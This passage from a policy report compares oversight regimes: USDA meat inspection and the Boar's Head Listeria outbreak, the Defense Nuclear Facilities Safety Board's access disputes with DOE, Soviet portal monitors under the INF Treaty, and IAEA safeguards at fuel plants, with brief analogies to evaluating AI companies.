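The 2019 rule also abolished the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants in the new system. The United Food and Commercial Workers, which represents many packinghouse workers, challenged this change in court in Minnesota. In March 2021 the court struck down that part of the rule because FSIS had asked for public comments on worker safety and then ignored them. FSIS's *Special Alert* (2021) told plants that the rest of the rule remained in effect and that they had 90 days to adjust.

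FSIS then let six plants run their lines faster on a trial basis while contractors studied the workers. In March 2025 USDA extended the trial and promised new rules. FSIS proposed them in February 2026 in *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) and a parallel document on poultry.

| Animal | Limit before | Proposed limit | Time per animal before | Time per animal at the faster speed |
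|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogs, new system | 1,106 an hour | None (trial plants ran at up to 1,450) | 3.3 seconds | 2.5 seconds at 1,450 an hour |
| Young chickens | 140 a minute | 175 a minute | 0.43 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| Turkeys | 55 a minute | 60 a minute | 1.1 seconds | 1.0 second |

On chicken lines in the newer poultry system, a single federal inspector sees every bird, so the inspector has only these times to examine each one. An inspector probably can't find much in a third of a second, and the proposals rely on the plant's sorters and on checks elsewhere in the building.

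According to the hog proposal, the average rate of *Salmonella* in the trial plants was 1.63 percent, against 1.66 percent in a national survey from 2010 and 2011. Inspectors also recorded fewer violations at the trial plants than at comparable traditional plants. For general sanitation, they found violations in 0.73 percent of checks at the trial plants and 5.86 percent at the traditional ones. The *Salmonella* result is reassuring, although the survey is old. I would put less weight on the violation rates, because they depend on what inspectors choose to write down, and an eightfold gap seems large for plants doing the same work.

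Worker safety is harder to judge. The contractors found that faster lines raised the risk of muscle and joint injuries at only one of the six plants, because injuries depended more on how many pieces each worker handled per minute. A plant that adds workers can speed up its line safely. But the trial admitted only plants without a workplace safety citation in the previous three years, so its results may understate the risk across the industry. FSIS now argues that it has no power to regulate worker safety and need not consider it, and it proposes to drop the yearly statement in which plants confirm that they monitor working conditions.

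The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) objects that plants would have to meet only a vague standard of "process control", while hog slaughter has no *Salmonella* standard. The industry responds in the Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that federal inspectors can slow or stop any line. For hogs, the proposal explicitly lets the inspector in charge slow a plant that loses control of its process or moves too fast for a proper inspection. Unlike a fixed limit, however, this power works only if the inspector is ready to use it against an unwilling plant manager.

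A separate final rule, which took effect on July 20, 2026, ended the requirement at all hog plants that someone cut into the lymph nodes of each hog's jaw and feel its organs. In the new system, that had been the sorters' job. According to the National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026), federal inspectors may still make the cuts when they see a reason to. The inspector still looks at every carcass, as the courts require, but the examination is now shorter and simpler.

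### Boar's Head

The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made ready-to-eat meats such as ham, bologna and liverwurst. *Listeria* is especially dangerous in these foods because it can grow in a refrigerator and people eat them without cooking them. In 2024, *Listeria* from the plant's products sickened 61 people in 19 states, and ten of them died, according to Food Safety Magazine.

The plant had held a federal grant of inspection since April 1984, but its inspectors worked for the Virginia Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services. The Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962 lets USDA use state inspectors in federally inspected plants. These plants follow federal rules and use the federal mark, and FSIS remains responsible for their inspection.

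Nearly two years before the listeria outbreak linked to the Boar's Head plant, inspectors reported rusted equipment, dripping condensation and green mold there, and warned of "major deficiencies" that could pose an "imminent threat" to food safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boar’s Head plant posed an ‘imminent threat’ years before listeria outbreak* (2024). The plant kept operating, and inspectors recorded 69 violations between August 1, 2023, and August 2, 2024, more than one a week. The Week (2024) reported problems on 57 days, including insects, black mold, a rancid smell in a cooler and puddles of blood on the floor.

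None of this stopped production. The recall began after Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in a sample of the company's products. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* reports that Boar's Head halted production at the plant in late July 2024, and that USDA suspended inspection there only after the outbreak had begun.

The inspectors could have tagged a moldy room, and FSIS could have suspended the plant, without notice if the dirt was bad enough to make the food unsafe. They probably didn't because the agency handles violations one at a time. An inspector writes a noncompliance record, the plant fixes that problem, and the inspector checks the repair and closes the record. Boar's Head told CBS News that its staff had immediately addressed every issue in the records. If so, the plant cleaned up 69 times without fixing whatever kept making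 it dirty. Stronger action required someone to read the records together, decide that they showed a failing plant, and persuade FSIS to act against a large company with no known illness to point to. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings likewise required someone to judge them together and push for stronger action.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. McClellan, members of Congress asked whether inspectors had really visited on every shift. Missed visits would matter, but inspectors still recorded problems on 57 days. The split between employers may have done more harm, because the people who saw the mold worked for Virginia and the officials who could suspend the plant worked for USDA. In its own review, published in January 2025, FSIS found that "inadequate sanitation practices" contributed to the outbreak. According to Meat+Poultry, the areas FSIS marked for improvement included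 oversight of state-staffed plants, inspector training and *Listeria* sampling.

That same month, USDA's inspector general was reviewing how the department had handled the plant, and the Justice Department was considering criminal charges, according to Fortune (2025). Some lawmakers believed newly released records pointed to a wider problem, in which case replacing the state inspectors would not be enough.

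Boar's Head announced in September 2024 that it would permanently close its Jarratt plant and stop making liverwurst, but it later planned to reopen the plant. FSIS will inspect the plant with its own staff and watch it more closely for the first 90 days.

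## Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board inspectors at weapons sites

The resident inspectors at American nuclear weapons sites have very little power, unlike the officials at Boar's Head, who had strong powers but did not use them in time. The inspectors can enter the buildings, question the staff and report what they see, but neither they nor their agency can issue orders.

The inspectors at weapons sites work for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board). The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites where the United States makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons, and it hires private contractors to run most of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally does not regulate these sites, so DOE is the owner, the customer and the safety regulator.

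During the Cold War the government kept outside inspectors away from weapons sites to maximize production, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Revelations about reckless operations led Congress to create the Board in September 1988. Congress left DOE to regulate itself, with the Board as an outside adviser. By law, the Board is to inform the Secretary of Energy "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator", a phrase that a DOE official quotes in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

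### Advice that requires an answer

The Board is meant to have five members, all nuclear safety experts appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Under 42 USC 2286a, it reviews DOE's safety standards, investigates accidents and unsafe practices, studies the design and operation of facilities, and makes recommendations. It cannot issue a license, impose a fine or shut anything down. It also reviews new facilities during construction, but by law nothing it does in these reviews may "delay or prevent" the work.

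The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which follows a procedure in 42 USC 2286d:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version, so that DOE can comment.
2. The Board sends the final recommendation and opens it to public comment.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
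4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board reaffirms or revises its recommendation. The Secretary then makes a final decision within 30 days, publishes the reasons and reports them to Congress.
5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, DOE must produce a plan within 90 days and normally has a year to carry it out.

The Board sends its recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who can reject them but must do so publicly and give reasons. If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat, it also sends the recommendation to the President, who makes the decision. The Board can also set a deadline for the Department of Energy to report on a particular safety question.

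Under 42 USC 2286c, the Secretary of Energy must "fully cooperate" with the Board and give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. A contractor owes the same access only "to the extent provided in such contract" or with its consent, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2286c*. The Board therefore depends on DOE to write its access into the contracts, whereas the NRC has a right to enter Clinton that Constellation cannot bargain over.

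### Weekly reports

In its report on fiscal 2025, DNFSB (2026) counted 14 resident inspectors. They worked at five of DOE's ten active defense nuclear sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025): Hanford in Washington State, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Pantex in Texas, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which includes the Y-12 weapons plant. Each site had just under three inspectors on average, and Hanford covers about 580 square miles.

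The residents walk through facilities, watch hazardous work and emergency drills, and sit in on contractors' meetings. Each week, the residents at a site send the Board's headquarters a short report on what went wrong and what the contractor plans to do about it. They wrote 249 of these reports in fiscal 2025, nearly one per site per week. The Board has traditionally posted them on its website, so a manager who is slow to fix a problem knows that the delay may become public. The Board tries to settle most concerns informally and saves letters and recommendations for larger ones.

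For example, the Board reported that on October 28, 2026, residue in a filter caught fire inside a sealed safety box while workers at the Savannah River laboratory were trying to recover a rare type of plutonium. They had done the job before, but with far smaller amounts. The extinguisher failed to put out the fire and released chemicals into the room, which irritated a worker's skin and eyes. The fire burned for 45 minutes, and some emergency responders could not get through security because their badges lacked the right markings.

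On November 30 the Board released a one-page report with these details. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* reports that by December 2 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, was reviewing its emergency response plans. The NNSA maintained that the public had never been at risk, while a local watchdog group was still calling on DOE to release its own report. The review came five weeks after the fire and had not yet changed any procedures.

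The Board went further in an older case at Savannah River, formally recommending in 2019 that DOE improve safety at the site's facilities for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. DOE rejected the recommendation but went on to upgrade safety systems and study how to protect nearby workers if, for example, an earthquake started a fire. In October 2023 the Board told DOE to report on this progress every year. The report due on April 4, 2026 had not arrived when Patricia Lee, the Board's only remaining member, wrote to the Secretary later that month to complain (Lee, 2026). DOE might have made some of the upgrades without the Board, but the Board's requests at least gave outsiders a way to tell whether the work was continuing.

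### Order 140.1

For about two decades, DOE dealt with the Board under a manual that the two agencies first developed together in 1996. In May 2018 DOE replaced it with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the Board because it considered the order an internal document. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that Dan Brouillette, then the deputy secretary, testified that the manual was outdated and had blurred the line between DOE, which runs and regulates the sites, and its outside advisers.

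The Board's chairman objected in September 2018 that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's ability to do its job. DOE replied that the order gave directions only to its own staff and did not hinder the Board's oversight. However, the Board gets its information from DOE's staff and contractors, so requiring them to withhold information restricts the Board too. GAO found that the order limited access in ways the statute did not. The order also departed from the long practice of letting the Board's staff attend certain safety meetings at Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

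In December 2019 Congress amended the Board's statute through the defense act for fiscal 2020, replacing "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" (U.S. Code notes, 2023).

| Subject | Order 140.1 (2018) | Statute after the 2019 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-hazard facilities | Outside the Board's access | Access whatever hazard category DOE assigns |
| Workers on site | Exempt from the Board's oversight, according to its chairman | The Board's mission expressly covers employees and contractors |
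| Drafts and internal deliberations | DOE may withhold them | The Board may see them but not publish them if the law protects them |
| Who decides what access the Board needs | DOE | The Board. The Secretary may refuse a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties |

DOE issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020. In October, GAO warned that DOE might still read the Secretary's power to refuse access too broadly, and recommended a written agreement between DOE and the Board. They signed one in February 2022.

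### The dispute returns

Lee (2026) told Congress in January that the Secretary had not formally denied any request in the previous six months, though answers were slow. But on January 28 the NNSA refused to let the Board rejoin its regular safety call with the sites. The next day it stopped sending the Board reports from its Nevada office, and in February it cut off the Board's access to databases there. The Board has no resident inspectors in Nevada, so its staff had relied on these reports and databases to follow work there.

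On March 10, Sosson and James McConnell of the NNSA sent DOE's field offices a memo on dealing with the Board. They described it as an advisory agency with no power to direct operations, and told managers to provide nothing that might fall outside its authority until headquarters and DOE's lawyers had reviewed the request. They also argued that the Board may review only standards already in force, so DOE need not show it drafts, and that its authority generally does not extend to the safety of nuclear weapons.

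Lee answered each of these points in her April letter. The statute grants whatever access "the Board considers necessary", which leaves DOE little room to decide what access the Board needs. Congress had already addressed drafts in 2019. The statute excludes weapons safety from the Board's functions, but the next sentence gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its other work. The Board's reading of the law on drafts and weapons information is much stronger than DOE's. DOE is right that some buildings on its sites are not defense nuclear facilities, but the statute does not let a field manager settle a dispute over a building's status by withholding reports.

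The Board's access to drafts matters because DOE is rewriting its safety rules. If DOE is right that it can withhold drafts, the Board can assess a rule only once it is in force, when changing it is much harder. The Board had asked for a memo on removing from DOE's rules the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", and DOE had not provided it by late April. The Arms Control Association argues that a DOE program called Project Velocity appears intended to weaken safety rules and oversight. DOE says its revisions will help it meet urgent production goals.

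The dispute also stopped a safety review at Pantex. The Board's staff wanted to check the electrical testers that workers use on weapons, since stray current in a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. The NNSA met with them twice, then suspended its help on March 11 while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

By July 10, Lee had reported eight explicit denials since January, and she called the access problems the most significant in the Board's history, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The Board still lacked full access in Nevada in late November, as the headline of Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) indicates. The statute does not let the Board fine a Secretary who refuses access. The Board must report denied requests to Congress every six months and then depends on Congress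 to act, as it did in 2019.

### A board of one

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, and to one on October 18, 2025, when acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended. The 2019 amendments that strengthened the Board's access also stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired. The term of the remaining member, Lee, ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). If nobody joins her by then, the Board will have no members.

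In 2025 GAO warned that after a year without a quorum the Board could offer DOE "only nonbinding advice", as The Spokesman-Review reported. In January 2026 the Board lost the procedure that forces the Secretary to answer its formal recommendations in public, though the Secretary could always reject them. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from DOE. Some DOE officials have since argued that without a quorum DOE need not respond to certain requests. Lee rejects this because the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many seats are filled.

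Summers said in October 2025 that the administration was vetting two candidates. By July 2026 President Trump had not announced any nominations, and the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the empty seats that November. But the White House has not tried to close the agency through its budget. It requested $45 million for fiscal 2027, up from the $42 million Congress provided for 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

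### What publicity can do

DOE argues that the Board should remain advisory because one official should be responsible for running the sites. The Secretary has to weigh safety against security and the demand for weapons, and answers for the result. A resident who tells a contractor to stop a job has none of that responsibility, and the contractor may find it easier to comply than to argue. The March memo therefore let field offices disregard any such instruction. DOE's argument is a reasonable objection to an adviser giving orders, but a weaker reason to keep the adviser from reading reports or joining calls, since the Secretary can still reject the advice.

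Lee argues that outside scrutiny helps production because hidden risks could derail the weapons program. The Board's record suggests that DOE responds to it, but often slowly and on its own terms. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had determined whether faults running through an underground laboratory in Nevada could move in an earthquake. Scientists there conduct experiments that combine nuclear material with high explosives. That December DOE replied that the NNSA planned to investigate. In 2026 the Board was still waiting for substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026). Site staff had known about the faults since at least 1989. An agency with the power to stop work could have made the study a condition of further experiments.

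Unlike bank examiners, who have strong powers and work in secret, the Board has to rely on publicity, and DOE has some influence over that publicity. In July 2026 the Board announced that it was not posting its weekly resident reports and other technical documents while it worked with DOE to review them for sensitive information. Reports from inside a weapons plant do need such a check, but it also gives the overseen agency a chance to delay criticism. Evaluators at AI companies face the same risk when a company reviews their findings before publication. The Savannah River report did come out in November, and the press covered it within days, but a plutonium fire is newsworthy in itself. The weekly reports mostly concern smaller failures, such as a missed inspection or a faulty valve, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

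## Soviet monitors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah

In July 1988 the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at the gate of a privately owned rocket factory in Utah. They had far fewer rights than the Board's residents at American weapons sites. They could not enter the factory and could only watch what came out, but their job required little more than that.

Soviet monitors worked at the Hercules plant under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987. The two countries agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and never to make more. Inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles and visit its bases at short notice, but checking that a factory had stopped making a missile was harder.

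### Two missiles that looked alike

The difficulty was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to Joseph Harahan's official history of the inspections, in the chapter that the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles' first stages, canisters and railcars looked alike. The SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and its second stage was 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20's. The Americans worried that an SS-20 could leave Votkinsk in an SS-25's canister.

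American negotiators therefore insisted on permanent monitoring at the factory, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. In return, they had to open American plants to monitoring. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior US official said in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

Article XI(6) of the INF Treaty has two parts because the United States assembled no missile that could be confused with a banned one. According to NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), a country that assembles such a missile must accept monitors at that plant, and a country that doesn't must accept them at an agreed plant that used to make banned missiles. The treaty names Votkinsk and Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, which made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. Since the Pershing work had already ended, the Soviet monitors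 were in Utah mainly for reciprocity.

Monitoring could last up to 13 years. After the first two years, both sides would lose the right to monitor if neither assembled a look-alike missile for 12 months in a row. Only the Soviet Union was making one, so its inspectors could stay in Utah only as long as Votkinsk kept producing it.

### The rules at the gate

Each side could station up to 30 of its own citizens as inspectors. The host could reject any name on the other side's list within 20 days, which gave it more say over who inspected it than a bank has over its examiners. Once accepted, inspectors had much the same legal protection as diplomats. They could not interfere with the factory's work, and they needed their own government's permission to disclose what they learned.

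The Inspection Protocol, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, sets out how portal monitoring worked:

1. The host keeps an agreed perimeter around the site and designates one main exit, the portal, with at most one road and one rail line. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, must leave through the portal. The site can have two other exits, which the inspectors watch with sensors.
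2. Before a shipment that is large and heavy enough to be such a missile or stage reaches the portal, the host tells the inspectors and declares whether it contains one that size.
3. The inspectors can weigh and measure any vehicle that leaves. If it is too small or too light to hold the missile or stage, they must let it go without looking inside.
4. If the vehicle is big enough but the host says it carries no such missile, the inspectors can look inside. If they find a large enough container or covered object, the host has to show that it is not a banned missile or stage.
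5. If the host says the vehicle does carry a missile of that size, the inspectors can weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they can also have a canister opened and measure the stages. The missile stays inside.

The inspectors chose which canisters to open. Suppose 80 left the plant in a year and they picked eight at random. They would have had a one in ten chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, but about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one if 20 were hidden. Random openings could therefore deter cheating on a scale that mattered militarily. Imaging was meant to cover the canisters that stayed shut.

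### An ordinary day

Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other Soviet inspectors landed in Utah on July 2, 1988. They waited until July 5 to start work because of the July 4 holiday, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

Plant No. 1 was still a working factory, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and watched every vehicle that left through the portal or the other two exits. They also patrolled the two-mile fence around the plant's 185 acres at random times, usually on foot.

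Most vehicles were too small to need further attention. Larger ones had to take a specially built road to the Soviet inspection area. There, inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check for cargo more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage, according to FAS's copy of Harahan. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length to 3.25 meters. American escorts watched and confirmed the measurements.

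By mid-October 1988 the Soviets could watch the traffic from a prefabricated data center flown in from the Soviet Union. They later added cameras and switches at the gate, but chose not to install an imaging machine. Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the Americans a report with the number of large missile shipments and a list of the measurements. Both sides signed it and kept a copy.

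At Votkinsk, 23 of the 30 Americans worked for the Hughes Technical Services Company under a $1.8 million contract, because the U.S. government wanted to keep its new inspection agency small. Military officers and civilian officials led the team. Even the team's nurse, Phyllis Sanders, took 12-hour shifts monitoring traffic from a small metal building. The Americans lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask to leave 24 hours in advance, and the Soviets often refused.

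This isolation did not keep the two sides apart for long. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships and even marriages between the inspectors and their hosts. At a bank, such ties might make an examiner less willing to write a critical report. They were less of a risk here because measuring a railcar's length leaves little room for judgment. The Americans also worked in pairs, and the Soviets changed their team leader in Utah about every two months, though some leaders came back several times.

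### Hercules and the government

The treaty bound the US government, but Hercules, a private company, had not signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) reported that days after the signing, the company's local spokesman did not know where the Soviets would live or exactly how they would operate. On the day the treaty took effect, the Washington Post ran the headline "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming", which Harahan cites in FAS's *Notes*.

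Hercules depended heavily on missile work, which made it hard to refuse the monitors. Its Magna operation employed 4,000 people, and the spokesman said that 75 to 80 percent of it was "missile-oriented". Hercules made motors for the MX and Trident 2, two of the government's main nuclear missiles. The company probably cooperated more because of the prospect of future contracts than because of the treaty.

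In January 1988 the government set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) to carry out the treaty. It sent a small team to Magna that included contract specialists and security staff. The team worked with Hercules' managers to put up a nine-foot double fence around the former Pershing area, and trained every employee in the treaty and in security precautions. A week before the Soviets arrived, OSIA's director, General Roland Lajoie, praised the company for its cooperation after a difficult start.

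The arrangement also limited what Hercules had to reveal. The inspectors could not see from outside how the company made its motors, and they had no right to monitor the other plants in the complex, which worked on newer missiles. American escorts accompanied them, Lajoie said, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". According to FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Plant No. 1 was the only American defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection.

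The host had to maintain the perimeter. The inspecting country paid for its own team's food, housing and medical care, and for the utilities and site preparation that its monitoring equipment needed. The Soviets first lived in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City. The US government then built them a $1.6 million complex in nearby West Jordan, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the Soviet government paid for it, according to FAS.

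With permission, the inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, but only for leisure. They spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, always with OSIA escorts, but could not visit private homes.

### The X-ray dispute

The Americans considered an X-ray scanner called CargoScan essential at Votkinsk, since it could measure the second stage inside a closed canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed allowing imaging devices at the plant, but the scanner was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the scanner together, and whether it was safe. They wanted to be sure it would photograph no more of the missile than the Americans needed to measure it, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

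On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could keep it in sight. On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that they were removing it. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken, and asked to look inside the canister. The Soviets opened it. Two more missile cars then left without a scan, despite American objections.

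Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments spent five days in Votkinsk working out new procedures that met the Soviet concerns and still let the scanner do what the treaty required. The scanner was in use by the end of March, according to FAS.

Peterson had no stop power. His team could document a violation but could not hold a railcar, much as the Board can report denied access but cannot compel the Department of Energy to grant it. But the United States could have backed his team by retaliating against the Soviet monitors in Utah or, in the extreme case, by withdrawing from the treaty on six months' notice.

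The Soviets refused one method of inspection but still let the Americans measure the cars and look inside the first canister, so the dispute weakened the check without ending it.

### START and the end of monitoring

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994, used the same method for longer-range missiles. Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol made the first stage of the MX missile. American inspectors at Votkinsk now worked under both treaties. START capped longer-range missiles instead of banning them, so its monitors counted missiles as they left the factory. This mattered most for mobile missiles, which are hard to track by satellite.

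Monitoring rights under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, 13 years after it took effect. The inspectors at Magna went home, and workers moved the inspectors' data center and booths to Wendover, Utah, for storage, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009. The next treaty, New START, did not provide for permanent monitors.

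### Why the gate was enough

Portal monitoring worked because the banned object was large and easy to count, and had to leave by a known gate. A missile has no military use inside the factory, so to deploy SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have had to send each one past the American inspectors in a railcar. The inspectors only had to check whether each large object that came out was a banned missile, and the host had to help them do so. They could do this without understanding the factory or trusting its managers.

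The portal monitors had a size limit to apply, so they needed much less expertise and judgment than the inspectors at Davis-Besse or JPMorgan. The residents at Davis-Besse had to work out what rust-colored deposits meant, and JPMorgan's examiners had to notice that a report had stopped arriving. The monitors also learned few of the factory's secrets, so Hercules could put up with them.

Few industries have a point that everything dangerous must pass through. Inspectors at nuclear fuel plants often have to account for powders and liquids, and AI models are files that can be copied.

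Even for missiles, monitors at the gate could check only what left that factory while they were there. In 1990, during the X-ray dispute, Washington was also questioning Moscow about SS-23 missiles in East Germany. The treaty banned the SS-23, and Votkinsk had assembled it. Moscow answered that it had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect. Inspectors who arrived in July 1988 could not have checked that claim from the gate. Nor could monitors at Votkinsk have ruled out a secret factory elsewhere, so the treaty also relied on satellites and short-notice visits.

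The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019, ending the treaty. That dispute did not involve the plant gate.

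## International inspectors at nuclear fuel plants

Workers at a reprocessing plant chop up spent nuclear fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or into bombs. Most of the plutonium sits in tanks and pipes behind thick concrete, so inspectors cannot simply count what leaves by the gate, as the Soviets did at Magna. Enrichment plants are also sensitive. They raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that most reactors need, and similar machines could raise it to the 90 percent that suits a bomb.

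The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, sends inspectors to nuclear fuel plants in most of the world. In the European Union, the European Commission has its own inspectors under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Both bodies try to detect the diversion of nuclear material, above all to weapons, and call this work safeguards. They leave accidents to national regulators such as the NRC.

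### From the treaty to the operator

Private operators have not signed any treaty, so their duty to admit IAEA inspectors depends on a series of documents:

1. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
2. Each country signs an agreement with the IAEA. Most follow the model in IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.
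3. The country writes the duties into its own law. In Japan, the law on nuclear materials and reactors obliges operators to let IAEA inspectors in.
4. The IAEA and the government negotiate a confidential document for each plant. It lists the "strategic points" inspectors may visit on routine inspections and the reports the operator must file.

Inspectors' routine access is therefore much narrower than an NRC resident's, which is unfettered. They also may not run equipment or give orders to the staff. The IAEA cannot fine the operator or shut the plant, but if inspectors find a problem that the country will not fix, the agency's Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council.

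Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspection days a year, each up to eight hours of work by one inspector. The limit for a plant handling plutonium is 30 × √E days a year, where E is its yearly throughput or its stock of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year could get about 2,680 days, or 21,500 hours, which would let the IAEA keep two inspectors there around the clock and sometimes a third. The governments that negotiated the formula wanted to limit the burden on their industries, but they allowed constant presence at the plants with the most plutonium.

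Euratom's authority is more direct than the IAEA's. Its treaty gives Commission inspectors access at all times to places, records and the people who handle nuclear material, and Commission regulations bind operators directly. The Commission can warn a company, put it under outside management for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material, and no IAEA official has comparable power over a company. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States.

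Euratom and the IAEA often inspected the same European plants, and the European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA over how to carry out their joint agreement. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share the work to avoid duplicating inspections.

### The American offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, to accept safeguards. During the negotiations in the 1960s, other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American competitors. In response, the United States offered to open its own plants to inspection, except those with "direct national security significance". According to FAS' text of the agreement, INFCIRC/288, the offer was meant to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The Senate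 approved the agreement unanimously in July 1980, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it took effect that December, according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

The government made the offer voluntarily, but a company that the IAEA selects must comply. Part 75 of the NRC's regulations covers everyone who holds or has applied for an NRC license, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The NRC then notifies the operator in writing, and the operator must submit information about the facility, keep accounts of its nuclear material, and admit IAEA inspectors. The inspectors may come to verify the facility information, for routine inspections, or for special inspections, which the IAEA can request when the usual information is not enough. A company that refuses faces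 NRC penalties.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) extended reporting and access duties to licensees that the original agreement had not covered. The Additional Protocol supplements that agreement and gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

The IAEA has selected few American plants for inspection because it has too few inspectors to assign many to a country that already has nuclear weapons. But a selected plant would have the same legal obligation to accept inspectors as a plant in Japan.

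### What measurement can and cannot detect

The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which some critics think is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb would take 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a country with little technical skill and 3 kg for a very skilled one.

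Inspectors check a plant's plutonium much as an accountant checks a shop's stock. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts can fail to balance even when no plutonium is missing, because the measurements are imperfect. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, the operator can only estimate its plutonium content before dissolving it, and some plutonium sticks to the pipes. The IAEA usually plans for an error of about 1 percent of throughput at such a plant. For a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

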